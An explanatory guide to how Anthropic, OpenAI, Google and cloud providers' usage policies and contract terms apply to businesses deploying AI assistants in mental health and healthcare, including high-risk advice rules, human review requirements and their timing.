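# What AI developers require of businesses that deploy assistants in mental health and healthcare

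## What are these usage policies, and whom do they bind?

A usage policy is a set of rules that the developer of an AI model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, sets for everyone who uses the model. A business that builds a product on the model accepts the policy along with the developer's commercial terms, so breaking the policy also breaches a contract. In mental health and healthcare, the policies cover matters such as when a qualified person must check the model's output and what people must know about the AI that advises them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version in force since 12 November 2026, does not ban any industry as such, so a company may sell a mental-health product built on Anthropic's models if it meets the policy's conditions.

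A small company might run a subscription app that offers supportive chat to people with low mood. The replies come from a model that the company rents from a developer and reaches over an API, an interface that lets one company's software call another's. The company designs the app, writes the standing instructions that steer the model and collects the monthly fee. It is the deployer (some developers say "operator"), and the subscriber is the end user. The deployer may also buy access to the model through a cloud provider or reseller instead of directly from the developer.

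### The chain of contracts

A deployer that buys directly from Anthropic accepts its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which permit a customer to power products for its own customers and end users. These terms incorporate the usage policy by reference, which makes it part of the contract without copying it in. The clause reads "Customer and its Users may only use the Services in compliance" with the terms, and "Users" here means the app's subscribers.

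The subscriber's contract is with the deployer. She has signed nothing with Anthropic, and a contract does not ordinarily bind people outside it. Anthropic nevertheless says its policy applies to end users of products that integrate Claude, its family of models, as well as to individuals on its own apps, businesses on the API, and customers who come through cloud providers and authorised resellers. In practice, including end users has force because Anthropic may suspend the deployer's access if a subscriber breaks the policy, and because the deployer must defend Anthropic against third-party claims over such a breach.

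An earlier edition of Anthropic's commercial terms required deployers only to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that their end users complied. The current clause has no such qualifier, so on its face it makes deployers answerable even for breaches they tried to prevent. In *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a commentary on the new policy, the law firm Marks & Clerk suggests that companies with customer-facing chatbots check whether their own terms of use address conduct that could put them in breach. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, requires deployers under its customer agreement to include an acceptable use policy in their contracts with end users.

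OpenAI similarly binds business customers to its usage policies by contract. Its older *Business Terms* incorporated the usage policies and several other documents as "OpenAI Policies". In the May 2025 Services Agreement, the customer promised not to break those policies or permit its end users to break them, and took responsibility for what people did through its application. The edition that took effect on 1 January 2026 also covers the API, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

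The two developers differ more in how they define the people under the rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, apply to any use of OpenAI's services, but some rules cover only certain people. The rule on tailored advice (advice fitted to a person's situation, where giving it requires a licence) covers those who build or offer AI tools for others, so a subscriber cannot break it by asking the app a question. Anthropic calls everyone a "user" and requires "users" to arrange human review of high-risk advice. Read literally, that includes the person with low mood, who is unlikely to be able to have a clinician check the reply. The sensible reading is that the duty falls on whoever delivers the advice, though Anthropic does not say so explicitly.

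Deployers appear to be bound by the developer's rules even when they buy from someone else. Anthropic's usage policy applies even if a deployer buys Claude through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry and never deals with Anthropic. The reseller Carahsoft passes on a version of Anthropic's commercial terms with provisions for US federal customers, and this version keeps the clause that requires the customer and its users to follow the usage policy. The OpenAI agreement that Carahsoft passes on also lets OpenAI use customer content to enforce its policies.

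A deployer may, however, read an old copy of the policies. The documentation of Databricks, a cloud data platform, includes a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) printed on 7 November 2025, a year before the current version took effect. A deployer that relied on that copy today would miss a change in the wording on human review.

Some customers also have individual terms. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor use restrictions for certain governmental customers, which could help a public health agency but not a commercial app. OpenAI may grant case-by-case exceptions to specific partners in any field, but these cover only the approved use under the approved conditions. Its one example is national security, intelligence and law enforcement. OpenAI's *We’re updating our Usage Policies* confirms that express permissions in existing agreements still apply after the latest revision. Two mood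 apps on the same OpenAI model could therefore be under different rules, and an outsider could not tell from the published policy.

### Bans, conditions and product terms

The mood app must follow three kinds of rules: bans that apply to everyone, conditions on certain uses, and terms for a particular product. Anthropic divides its policy into three different categories, but these cover only the bans and conditions. The product terms are in separate documents.

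Both developers forbid using their models to promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. These bans apply regardless of who the user is or how carefully the business runs its product, even if a professional supervises the use.

Some uses are allowed only if the deployer meets certain conditions. Anthropic's main conditions apply to what it calls a High-risk AI Recommendation, meaning advice or a decision about an individual in a listed area such as medicine or access to healthcare. A qualified person must review the recommendation first, and the individual must know that AI produced it. Assessing, diagnosing or treating a mental health condition counts as high-risk, but general wellness content about sleep or stress does not. Supportive chat for low mood does not fit clearly into either category. Whether or not such chat counts as high-risk, the app must tell people that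 they are talking to an AI, as Anthropic requires of every consumer-facing chatbot.

OpenAI writes its conditions into its list of prohibitions, so they are easy to misread as outright bans. It forbids AI tools that give tailored advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", and it forbids automating high-stakes actions in medicine and other sensitive areas "without human review". Each prohibition applies only when that involvement or review is missing.

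Product terms are the easiest to overlook. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November 2026, include separate provisions for individual products, such as ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version of the chatbot for healthcare organisations. Those provisions do not apply to the mood app, which runs on the API, but a general clause on medical use does. In that clause, OpenAI says its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and it makes the deployer responsible for complying with the law in any healthcare use. The service terms also prevail over the main agreement where the two conflict.

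That clause is in some tension with the usage policies, which allow tailored medical advice if a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Read literally, the clause only describes what OpenAI made its services for and does not prohibit any use. But a deployer who read only the usage policies would not know that OpenAI disclaims the purpose they bought the model for.

Anthropic's commercial terms work similarly and incorporate a set of Service Specific Terms. Anthropic also lists separate terms for schools in its directory of legal documents.

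### How a policy differs from training, filters and law

A usage policy governs what people and companies do with a model. Training shapes how the model behaves, for instance by making it more likely to suggest professional help when someone describes a crisis, and this behavior carries over to some degree into every app built on the model. Safety filters check individual exchanges and may block a reply.

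Neither matches the policy exactly. Anthropic notes that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. More important for a health product is the opposite case, in which the model answers normally while the deployer is in breach. This can happen because the model usually lacks information about whether a clinician will read the reply before the subscriber does.

Anthropic's 2026 policy adds a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards its models. Some Claude models can end an abusive conversation, and Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* reports that this will remain the main way of enforcing the ban. The model can help enforce this rule because the cruelty takes place in the conversation, but if a business skips a clinical review, the developer has to find out some other way because the review would take place elsewhere.

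Both companies' terms forbid illegal use, so a deployer that breaks health law also breaches its contract. But complying with the policy does not make a product lawful. Anthropic tells users to follow local law wherever it conflicts with the policy or adds to it, and OpenAI says much the same of legal and professional duties. The commercial terms provide remedies between developer and deployer, so a subscriber harmed by the app would normally have to rely on the general law or on her own contract with the deployer. A developer can also change its policy far faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Anthropic may change its commercial terms on 30 days' notice, or immediately when the change responds to new law.

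### From advance approval to monitoring

OpenAI used to review applications in advance. Its changelog records detailed case-by-case requirements in March 2021 and, by that November, lists of uses that it almost always approved and uses that it disallowed. In March 2022 it reorganised the policy document around "App Review". It began dropping this requirement on 25 October 2022, when developers who complied with the policies still had to submit an application but no longer had to wait for approval. On 9 November it stopped requiring registration and said it would instead look for violations through automated and manual monitoring.

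Since the change, the deployer of a product like the mood app, rather than OpenAI, makes the first judgement about whether its chat amounts to licensed advice. OpenAI may learn of a mistake only after people have begun to use the product. The old system was presumably slow and would be hard to run for the number of applications that exist today. But without advance review, how well a policy works depends on how accurately the deployer interprets it and how well the developer monitors use.

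Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has again required businesses to get advance approval before letting third parties access its models directly. An app that only uses a model to power its own features does not need approval, so the mood app can still launch without OpenAI reviewing it first. A platform that gave clinics direct access to the models to build their own assistants might well need it.

OpenAI's later revisions concern the content of the rules. In February 2023 it merged its separate policies on use cases and content, and gave more specific guidance for industries it considered high-risk. In October 2025 it adopted one set of policies for all its products. OpenAI says the October 2026 revision, among other things, clarifies the requirements for high-stakes uses, but the revision also extends them somewhat. The 2025 text forbade automating high-stakes *decisions* without human review,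 while the new text covers *actions*, including transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. A business could have argued that the old wording didn't cover an assistant that files a patient's insurance paperwork, but that argument is much weaker under the new wording.

In 2024, Anthropic merged its lists of prohibited uses and prohibited business cases into one set of universal standards (*Updating our Usage Policy*). It also introduced high-risk requirements, which are extra safety measures for organisations whose products affect healthcare decisions or legal guidance. A year later, it limited these requirements to consumer-facing outputs (*Usage Policy Update*).

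The rewrite that Anthropic announced on 8 October 2026 does not repeat the consumer-facing limit. Anthropic described this part of the rewrite, too, as an effort to "clarify our requirements for high-risk use cases in areas like health and finance". Most of the press attention went to the rule about cruelty. Digital Trends' *You can argue with Claude, but don’t be a bully, says Anthropic* mentions the review and disclosure duties, but says nothing really changes for most readers. That is fair for people who chat with Claude at home, but it would mislead a company whose tool produces treatment recommendations for hospital staff, because the company could previously argue that the limit exempted it.

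After the announcements, deployers had 35 days to adapt to Anthropic's rewritten policy before it took effect, and 30 days for OpenAI's. Much of the published advice about both policies predates these rewrites, so readers need to check which version it describes.

| Developer | Announced | In force from | Main change for health products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 May 2024 | 6 June 2024 | First high-risk requirements |
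| Anthropic | 15 August 2025 | 15 September 2025 | High-risk requirements only for consumer-facing outputs |
| OpenAI | 29 October 2025 | 29 October 2025 | One policy for all products |
| Anthropic | 8 October 2026 | 12 November 2026 | New definition of high-risk recommendations, without the consumer-facing limit |
| OpenAI | 21 October 2026 | 20 November 2026 | Human review for high-stakes actions as well as decisions |

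## When does a wellbeing assistant fall under the health rules?

Whether a wellbeing assistant falls under the health rules depends mostly on what its output does for a particular person, but each developer uses different criteria. Anthropic lists specific acts, such as diagnosing a condition or adjusting a medication. OpenAI's rules apply to tools that give other people tailored advice that requires a licence. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers automated decisions that harm a person's rights in fields such as healthcare. A business could therefore need a clinician to check its app's replies when using one developer's model but not another's.

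### Three ways of drawing the line

Anthropic's "Medical" heading covers diagnosing a condition and recommending, starting, stopping or adjusting a treatment. It also covers interpreting a person's symptoms or test results to triage them (decide how urgently the person needs care), make a diagnosis, plan treatment or advise on risks and side effects. Assessing, diagnosing or treating a mental health condition counts too. This applies whatever the product is called, so a "wellness companion" that tells a subscriber she has an anxiety disorder has diagnosed a condition.

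Some health decisions involve no medical advice, and Anthropic lists these separately. "Healthcare access" covers setting someone's place on a waiting list, deciding whether they are eligible for a treatment or programme, and denying or ending their care. "Insurance" covers decisions on claims and coverage, including prior authorisation, an insurer's advance agreement to pay for a treatment. A clinic that uses Claude to rank its waiting list for therapy is making high-risk recommendations even if no patient talks to the model.

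Anthropic also has a list for hardware. If a model adjusts the electrical stimulation from a worn device without human approval, Anthropic treats this as a "High-risk Physical Action" and requires a qualified person who can stop it. A company that pairs its wellbeing chat with a brain-stimulation headband would also need to check this list. Household devices are exempt if they stay within the manufacturer's safety limits and can cause nothing worse than discomfort or inconvenience.

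OpenAI does not list medical acts, and its tailored-advice rule does not specify a jurisdiction, so whether advice requires a licence presumably depends on the law where the deployer or the end user is. Some US states require a licence for nutrition counselling and others do not, so the rule might cover a diet coach in one state but not in the next. OpenAI doesn't have to rewrite the rule to follow local law, but deployers can't tell from the policy alone whether their assistant's advice requires a licence.

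OpenAI's rule on high-stakes actions applies regardless of licensing. An assistant that cancelled a patient's treatment sessions on its own could break it without giving any advice.

For conversational products, Google's test is the narrowest. Its December 2024 policy prohibits automated decisions without human supervision if they have a "material detrimental impact on individual rights" in a high-risk domain. Advice is not a decision in the ordinary sense, because the person can ignore it. A chatbot that told someone to stop taking an antidepressant would be dangerous, but it would not clearly violate this rule. Google may also make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms. A product that passes this test may still face other health rules in the terms of individual Google products.

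### What Anthropic excludes

Anthropic publishes a list of activities that are related to high-risk recommendations but don't trigger the requirements. Four of them matter most for health products:

- general information about conditions and treatments that the model does not fit to the person's own situation
- wellness content, for instance lessons on how to sleep better, eat well or manage stress
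- help with understanding a diagnosis or advice that a qualified person has already given
- internal drafting, research, summarising or analysis that is not itself the recommendation someone receives

Anthropic says these examples are not exhaustive, so an activity can fall outside the rules without matching any of them. A product can also resemble one of the examples and still perform an act the rules list. For example, advice to spend less time in bed is both a common sleep tip and a standard part of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia. It is wellness content when given to someone who sleeps badly before exams, but it looks like a treatment recommendation when given to someone to treat their diagnosed insomnia.

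Two further exclusions could help deployers of mental-health tools. The requirements don't apply when the model carries out a decision a person has already made, or when it applies a fixed formula and "exercises no judgment about the individual". Many apps use a standard depression questionnaire in which the user rates a set of symptoms and the app adds up the ratings. The second exclusion probably applies if the app only reports the total. But if the model reads the user's own description of the past two weeks and concludes that she is moderately depressed, it has exercised judgment and assessed a mental health condition.

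Neither OpenAI's nor Google's usage policy has a comparable list of exclusions. The words "tailored" and "requires a license" in OpenAI's policy exempt some of the same uses, since general information is not tailored and most wellness content doesn't need a licence.

### Six products compared

The table applies each test to six products and to a supportive chat with someone who mentions a disorder. "Covered" means that the developer's conditions apply, such as a requirement that a person review the output, not that the developer bans the product. The verdicts are interpretations of the policy texts, not rulings by the developers.

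| Product | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep and stress coach | Outside, as wellness content | Probably outside, since such coaching rarely needs a licence | Outside, since it makes no decision |
| App that guides a user with depression through cognitive behavioural exercises | Probably covered, as treating a mental health condition | **Unclear**: depends on local licensing law | Outside, since it makes no decision |
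| Symptom-triage bot | Covered | Probably covered | **Unclear**: covered if it decides who gets care, but probably not if it only advises |
| Summariser of therapists' notes | Outside, as internal summarising | Probably outside | Outside, since it makes no decision |
| Tool that explains a diagnosis | Outside if a qualified person made the diagnosis and the tool adds no new advice | Probably outside, though no exclusion says so | Outside, since it makes no decision |
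| Insurer's prior-authorisation tool | Covered, but some full approvals need no human review | Covered, apparently for approvals as well as denials | Covered for denials |
| Supportive chat with someone who discloses a disorder | **Unclear** | **Unclear**: depends on how local law defines therapy | Outside, since it makes no decision |

Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches people to notice and test unhelpful patterns of thought. A deployer could argue that its app only teaches these skills, as a self-help book does. This argument is reasonable for an app aimed at the general public. It is weaker when the app has a record of the user's depression and the model chooses her next exercise on that basis, because choosing exercises to relieve someone's depression is hard to distinguish from treating it. The deployer would have a better case if a therapist had set the course and the model only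 presented each step, because a person would already have made the decisions. But many of these apps appeal to users because the model responds freely to what they write, which makes it difficult to claim that the model exercises no judgement.

The triage bot is the clearest case under Anthropic's policy, because the policy mentions triage under two headings. One covers bots that tell a subscriber how urgently she needs care, and the other covers hospital systems that rank patients in the queue. Under OpenAI's policy, telling someone what her symptoms mean is close to the core of what doctors need a licence to do. If the bot also books or refuses appointments, OpenAI's rule on high-stakes actions may apply. Under Google's policy, only a step such as refusing an appointment seems to count as a decision.

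A tool that summarises therapists' notes stays outside Anthropic's rules as long as it only summarises. A vendor might add a feature that reads the notes and proposes a diagnosis to the therapist. Anthropic excludes internal analysis only if it isn't the "ultimate" recommendation that someone receives. The exclusion plausibly applies if the therapist treats the proposal as one input and reaches her own conclusion, but it doesn't apply if she passes the proposal on to the patient unchanged. Whether the rules cover the feature therefore depends on how each therapist uses it, which the vendor usually cannot see. OpenAI's test is less of a problem here because a licensed professional is already involved.

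A tool that explains a diagnosis can describe bipolar II disorder and how it differs from bipolar I. If the user asks whether her dose is too high, an answer specific to her would be what Anthropic calls an additional recommendation, which the exclusion doesn't cover. The exclusion also assumes that a qualified person made the diagnosis. If the diagnosis came from a video or another chatbot, the tool may still explain the condition in general terms, but it shouldn't confirm that she has it.

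The three developers differ most clearly over the insurer's tool. Where the law permits, Anthropic lets an insurer approve prior authorisation without human review if a clinician has ordered the care and the decision is wholly favourable to the patient. Partial approvals, reduced amounts and approvals with conditions don't qualify. OpenAI has no such exception. Its rule on high-stakes actions covers steps that materially affect access to essential services in areas such as insurance, which, read literally, includes approvals. Google's policy covers only detrimental decisions, so it doesn't apply to approvals. An insurer that moved its tool from Claude to an OpenAI model might therefore have to add human review for requests it used to approve automatically.

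### How one conversation can cross the line

Each verdict in the table assumes that the product keeps to its purpose, but a chatbot may not. Suppose a subscriber to the sleep coach asks why she wakes at four every morning. The coach explains how stress and alcohol affect sleep, which is wellness content. The subscriber then mentions that she started taking an antidepressant last month. If the coach says that some antidepressants can disturb sleep, it is still giving general information.

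If the coach instead tells her the drug is probably causing her early waking, it has interpreted her symptoms to advise on side effects, which is on Anthropic's list. If it suggests she take the pill in the morning rather than at night, it has arguably adjusted her treatment. The conversation has moved from wellness content to medical advice within a few messages, even if the deployer never intended the coach to discuss medication.

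The subscriber's mention of the antidepressant did not by itself trigger the rules, because Anthropic's requirements apply to recommendations, not disclosures. But it made an ordinary, helpful reply much more likely to count as a recommendation. The deployer also can't wait until the conversation ends to classify it, because a qualified person must review high-risk advice before the subscriber sees it. An app without clinicians would need to limit the model to general information at that point.

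Read literally, Anthropic's list covers even some very cautious replies. If the coach tells the subscriber to see a doctor this week because of what she has described, it has interpreted her symptoms to decide how urgently she needs care, which is triage. A standing message that gives everyone the same advice would be general information. Anthropic probably doesn't want a clinician to approve every suggestion to see a clinician, but referrals aren't among the published exclusions, so the deployer has to rely on common sense.

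The conversation falls under OpenAI's health rules once the coach gives advice that requires a licence. Advice on when to take a prescribed drug may well require one, but the deployer would need to check local law. The conversation never falls under Google's health rules, because the coach makes no decision about the subscriber.

### Supportive conversation with someone who has a disorder

A harder case is a user who says she has bipolar disorder and wants to talk about a bad day at work. The assistant listens, reflects back what she said and asks how she feels. It doesn't diagnose her or suggest treatment. Anthropic's definition could be read as either including or excluding this conversation from the health rules.

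The main argument that this chat falls outside the rules is that Anthropic applies them to recommendations, and the assistant has only said things a friend could have said, without recommending anything. But Anthropic also includes "treating" a mental health condition and doesn't define the word. Supportive therapy is a recognised form of treatment, and much of it consists of listening and encouragement. If someone with bipolar disorder talks to the app every evening to stay stable, the app could reasonably be called part of her treatment. The exclusion for wellness content doesn't settle the question, because its examples are all forms of education and this conversation is closer to companionship.

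Coverage would be more likely if the assistant adapted its suggestions to the user's disorder. For example, telling her to skip a late party because lost sleep can set off a manic episode is a recommendation about managing her condition. Coverage would also be more likely if the deployer built the app for people with bipolar disorder. Anthropic does not say whether a product's purpose matters, but such a deployer would struggle to argue that its support had nothing to do with treatment.

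The rules are probably best read as covering a general companion app only once its replies address the disorder itself, while a business that deploys an app designed for people with a particular disorder should assume that they apply. A cautious deployer might still ask Anthropic because, if the rules do apply, a qualified person has to review the relevant replies before users receive them, and a live chat service can hardly work that way.

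OpenAI's test creates a similar uncertainty because it depends on whether a licence is required. People generally don't need a licence to offer emotional support but often need one to offer therapy, and the boundary between the two depends on how each jurisdiction defines therapy.

### Anthropic's consumer-facing limit

Deployers who checked Anthropic's rules before November 2026 may have reached a different answer, because the 2025 policy limited the requirements to consumer-facing outputs. Anthropic said then that the requirements did not apply to "business to business interactions", and presented this as a clarification needed as businesses used Claude more widely.

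The distinction was hard to apply in healthcare because it wasn't obvious whether some outputs counted as consumer-facing. A hospital might buy a triage tool from a vendor and show its output only to nurses, but that output determines how long a patient waits. Similarly, an insurer's staff use a prior-authorisation tool, but the patient receives the denial letter.

The 2026 text applies the requirements to "anyone who uses our products to make a High-risk AI Recommendation", which avoids the question. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, finds that seven broad high-risk categories became 11 named areas. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a German guide for product teams, reports that Anthropic says the duties stay the same and the new text specifies when they apply.

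This is broadly accurate about the duties, since Anthropic already mentioned human oversight and AI disclosure in 2025. It is less convincing about the scope, since vendors that sell only to hospitals can no longer rely on the business-to-business limit. Cornelißen also points out that once a rule is explicit, a customer or a company's own lawyers can hold the product team to it.

The change may still matter less than it appears to for tools that clinicians use. The exclusion for internal drafting and analysis exempts some of the uses that the old limit exempted, and a doctor who checks every suggestion may already meet the review requirement. The larger change for these vendors is probably disclosure, because patients who receive advice based on a high-risk recommendation must now be told that AI helped produce it, even if they never see the tool. The change applies in full to tools that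 act without a clinician, such as an automated system for denying care.

The 2025 policy treated automatically generated content for publication as high-risk, but Rijo notes that this category is gone. A mental-health website that publishes model-written articles about depression no longer needs human review and AI disclosure on that basis. Anthropic still prohibits it, like everyone else, from publishing misleading health information.

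### OpenAI's wording and the confusion of autumn 2025

The scope of OpenAI's rules has also changed, and many people misunderstood the October 2025 revision. The January 2025 text told users not to carry out activities that could significantly affect the "safety, wellbeing, or rights of others". CTV News reported that its examples included "providing tailored legal, medical/health, or financial advice". The October text instead barred the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved.

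Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Sets Policy Against Legal, Medical Advice*, reported in the legal news service Law360 that individuals could not use OpenAI's products to provide "any legal or medical advice". This summary omits the wording on tailoring, licences and professional involvement, which together determine what the rule covers. Some people went further and read the revision as a ban on health answers from ChatGPT. OpenAI rejected this, telling CTV News that the rule was "not a new change to our terms" and that ChatGPT would continue to help people understand legal and health information. That statement offers some support for treating a tool that explains a diagnosis as outside the rule, though OpenAI was discussing its own chatbot and wording it has since replaced.

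Lawyers who read the text closely did not see a ban either. The law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* explained that the tools would work as before and that users could still ask for medical advice. The firm saw the revision mainly as an attempt to limit OpenAI's liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* similarly described the terms as a way to shift responsibility to users. The terms may well have that effect, but OpenAI did not give it as a reason in its statement to CTV News. Baker Donelson also called the revision similar to Anthropic's August 2025 update. This could mislead a deployer, because Anthropic's update limited its health requirements to consumer-facing outputs.

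Part of the problem was that the word "provision" left open who was providing the advice. The provider could be a person using ChatGPT to advise someone else, or ChatGPT itself answering a question. The January text referred to the rights "of others", which suggested the first reading, but the October text dropped this phrase.

The 2026 wording removes this ambiguity by applying OpenAI's rule to those who build or offer AI tools, but it also seems to leave a gap. Suppose an unlicensed wellness coach types a client's symptoms into ChatGPT and passes on the answer as her own advice. The 2025 wording covered her if the advice required a licence, but the new wording doesn't appear to, because she hasn't built or offered an AI tool. Only licensing law would then restrict her. If she used Claude instead, Anthropic's policy would still require a qualified person to review the answer before her client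 received it.

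## When must a qualified person review the assistant's output?

Anthropic's policy requires a qualified person to review every High-risk AI Recommendation before the individual receives it or before anyone acts on it. Other developers and the large cloud providers also want human involvement in health uses, but they describe it more vaguely and mostly don't specify when it must happen. Timing is the most important part of these clauses for a live chat product, because a clinician can't approve a message the subscriber has already read.

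### What Anthropic asks of the reviewer

Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone with "the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field", who also holds a licence if the law requires one for the underlying activity. The same employee can therefore be qualified to review one message but not another. A counsellor trained in cognitive behavioural therapy could review an exercise for someone with depression, but probably not a suggestion to halve the dose of an antidepressant, because prescribing needs a different licence. A company whose app discusses both therapy exercises and medication would need reviewers from both professions, or would have to stop the app from discussing medication. If it had subscribers in several US states, it would also have to check where its reviewers may practise.

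In 2024 Anthropic asked for review by "a qualified professional in that field". The new text accepts experience where no licence is needed, which could help a peer-support service whose most capable staff have no professional title. The reviewer must still be a person, so a second model may screen the assistant's drafts but can't approve them.

Anthropic requires the qualified person to review the output "meaningfully" but does not define the word. At a minimum, the reviewer presumably needs to see enough of the conversation to judge the reply and have time to read it, which would rule out approving fifty drafts with one click.

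The reviewer must also have the authority to change the recommendation. An employee who may only pass drafts on or refer doubtful ones to a supervisor doesn't have it. A harder case is a clinician who may edit freely but whose employer expects her to clear a set number of drafts an hour. Anthropic doesn't discuss whether this pressure keeps her review from being meaningful.

A qualified person must review the assistant's decisions before anyone implements them. For example, a hospital can let the model rank its therapy waiting list overnight, as long as a qualified person reviews the ranking before it changes anyone's place. A qualified person must also review advice before it is delivered to "an individual who might rely on it". Telling users not to rely on the advice wouldn't obviously remove the need for review, since they still might. Reading a sample of transcripts each week is good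 practice, but it doesn't meet the requirement either.

Anthropic's timing requirement is looser when a model controls a device. A qualified person must be able to watch and stop it but need not approve each action in advance. Anthropic does not allow a similar arrangement for chat, in which a clinician would watch several conversations and interrupt when one went wrong.

The qualified person "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness" of the result. In 2024 Anthropic put that responsibility on the business instead. Anthropic's contract is with the business, and the reviewer hasn't signed it, so the clause probably requires the business to make sure that a particular person is responsible for each recommendation. If nobody is, the business still answers to Anthropic.

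Some decisions need no review if they are wholly favourable to the individual and the law allows review to be skipped. Besides the prior authorisations that an insurer may approve automatically, Anthropic lists paying an insurance claim, granting eligibility for a healthcare service or programme, and granting or continuing a public benefit. A clinic could therefore let the model admit people to an online therapy programme and send only the proposed refusals to its staff. This is less comfortable if the programme has only twenty places, because each automatic admission makes someone else's refusal more likely. Anthropic considers only the individual being assessed and does not discuss scarce places.

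Advice has no such exemption. Even a reassuring reply, such as one telling a subscriber that her palpitations are only anxiety, interprets her symptoms, so a clinician must approve it first. That seems sensible, since false reassurance can keep someone from seeking care she needs.

### Looser duties at OpenAI, Google and the cloud providers

OpenAI's usage policies do not define "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional." The professional could approve every reply, as under Anthropic's rule, or could instead write the protocol that the model follows, test the app before launch, or read a sample of conversations afterwards. How much involvement is appropriate presumably depends on what could go wrong, so an app that teaches breathing exercises to people with panic disorder should need less than one that discusses medication. But deployers have no published threshold for deciding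 how much is enough.

OpenAI comes closest to hinting at an answer in its service terms for agentic features, which carry out tasks for a user. It asks for oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", including a review of actions and communications. Those terms cover a different product, but they suggest that OpenAI expects more oversight for some tasks than for others.

OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic about credentials because it requires the professional to hold a licence. The difference is smaller than it seems, since OpenAI's rule applies only to advice that requires a licence.

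OpenAI's separate ban on automating high-stakes actions without human review doesn't require the reviewer to be a licensed professional. An administrator could review an insurance submission, and a receptionist could approve the assistant's cancellation of a course of therapy. The natural reading is that the person checks the action before it takes effect, although OpenAI doesn't say so. An assistant that both advises a patient to change her medication and sends the request to a pharmacy would need a licensed professional for the advice and a human reviewer for the request. One clinician could fill both roles.

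Google asks only for "human supervision" of harmful automated decisions. It sets no qualifications for the supervisor, who can oversee a system without seeing each decision.

Cloud providers have their own rules for deployers that rent a model through them. Microsoft's *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct*, in its April 2025 version, forbids decisions or actions "without appropriate human oversight" in applications that may cause physical or psychological harm. This clause covers far more mental-health products than Anthropic's, because almost any companion app could cause someone psychological harm. But it demands much less than human approval of each message. Microsoft wants people to be able to monitor an autonomous system, notice anomalies and intervene "when appropriate".

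Amazon Web Services sets a similar duty for what it calls consequential decisions. Its *Responsible AI Policy* (AWS, 2025) counts medical diagnosis and medical advice among these, so an assistant that only gives advice, and makes no decisions in Google's sense, may still need oversight under AWS's policy. The customer must assess the risks and put "appropriate human oversight" in place. A post on the AWS enterprise strategy blog describes several degrees of oversight, including having a person take part in each decision and having a person who has control of the system but is not involved in real time. The second arrangement could satisfy AWS in a suitable case but would not satisfy Anthropic, and a deployer that buys Claude through AWS must satisfy both.

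| Company | What triggers the duty | Who must be involved | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | High-risk recommendation | Qualified person, licensed if the law requires it | Before delivery or implementation |
| OpenAI, advice | Tailored advice that requires a licence | Licensed professional | Not stated |
| OpenAI, actions | High-stakes action in a sensitive area | Any person | Apparently before the action takes effect |
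| Google | Automated decision that harms a person's rights | Any person | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Decision or action in an application that may cause serious harm | Any person, with "appropriate" oversight | Not stated |
| AWS | Consequential decision, including medical advice | Any person, with "appropriate" oversight | Not stated |

### What a live chat service can do

If a subscriber to a mood app built on Claude asks whether she should stop taking her antidepressant because it makes her feel sick, the model can draft a reasonable answer in seconds. But a clinician must approve the answer before the app can show it to her, and one may not be available at 11 p.m.

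The cheapest solution is to limit the model to content that the rules exempt from review, so that the deployer needs no reviewers. The model can tell the subscriber that nausea is a common side effect of many antidepressants, that stopping suddenly can cause problems, and that the person who prescribed the drug can advise her. But she asked about herself, and the model has to keep its answers general even when she presses it.

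*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) measured how difficult it is to keep a chatbot from giving individual advice. The team at Google built g-AMIE, a chatbot designed to take a patient's history without giving such advice. A second model checks each reply for individual advice and can rewrite it up to three times. Across 60 scenarios played by actors, the chatbot still gave individual advice in 10% of consultations, compared with 28% for early-career primary care doctors under the same instruction. The test was strict, because the researchers counted referrals and lifestyle suggestions as advice. Even so, a deployer that relies only on restricting what the assistant says should expect some covered advice to get through.

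A deployer can also queue the model's drafts for a clinician to review. In the same study, g-AMIE wrote a case note, a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient after each conversation. An experienced doctor then edited the documents and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. This is close to what Anthropic requires. The review took doctors about 40% less time than a full consultation by text, although the consultation times came from an earlier study.

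An assistant may save clinicians less time on short messages than on whole consultations, because a short message takes little time to write anyway. Hospitals have tried using models to draft replies to patients, and *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of the practice. In real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used. Many felt less burdened, but measured time savings were inconsistent. Review can also make the product more like email than chat if a subscriber has to wait four hours for an answer.

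If a delay is unacceptable, the app can hand the conversation to a clinician. The model may summarise the chat for the clinician, because Anthropic's review requirement excludes internal summarising, and the clinician can then question the subscriber and answer her live. This is probably the best service and the most expensive, because somebody has to be on duty whenever the app is open. The app can instead refer her to her own doctor, which costs the deployer nothing but leaves her waiting for an appointment.

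Some deployers could do the review earlier, by having a therapist set each subscriber's programme and using the model only to explain it. Approving a library of standard replies is less certain to meet the review requirement. Even if a clinician has checked every reply, the model still chooses which one suits the subscriber, and that choice is arguably the recommendation. Under OpenAI's policy, however, the same library might well count as appropriate involvement.

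### An illustrative staffing calculation

In a hypothetical service that handles 5,000 conversations a day, 8% contain a recommendation that a clinician must review. At 4 minutes each, these 400 reviews take about 27 hours, so the service needs five clinicians who each spend 6 hours a day reviewing.

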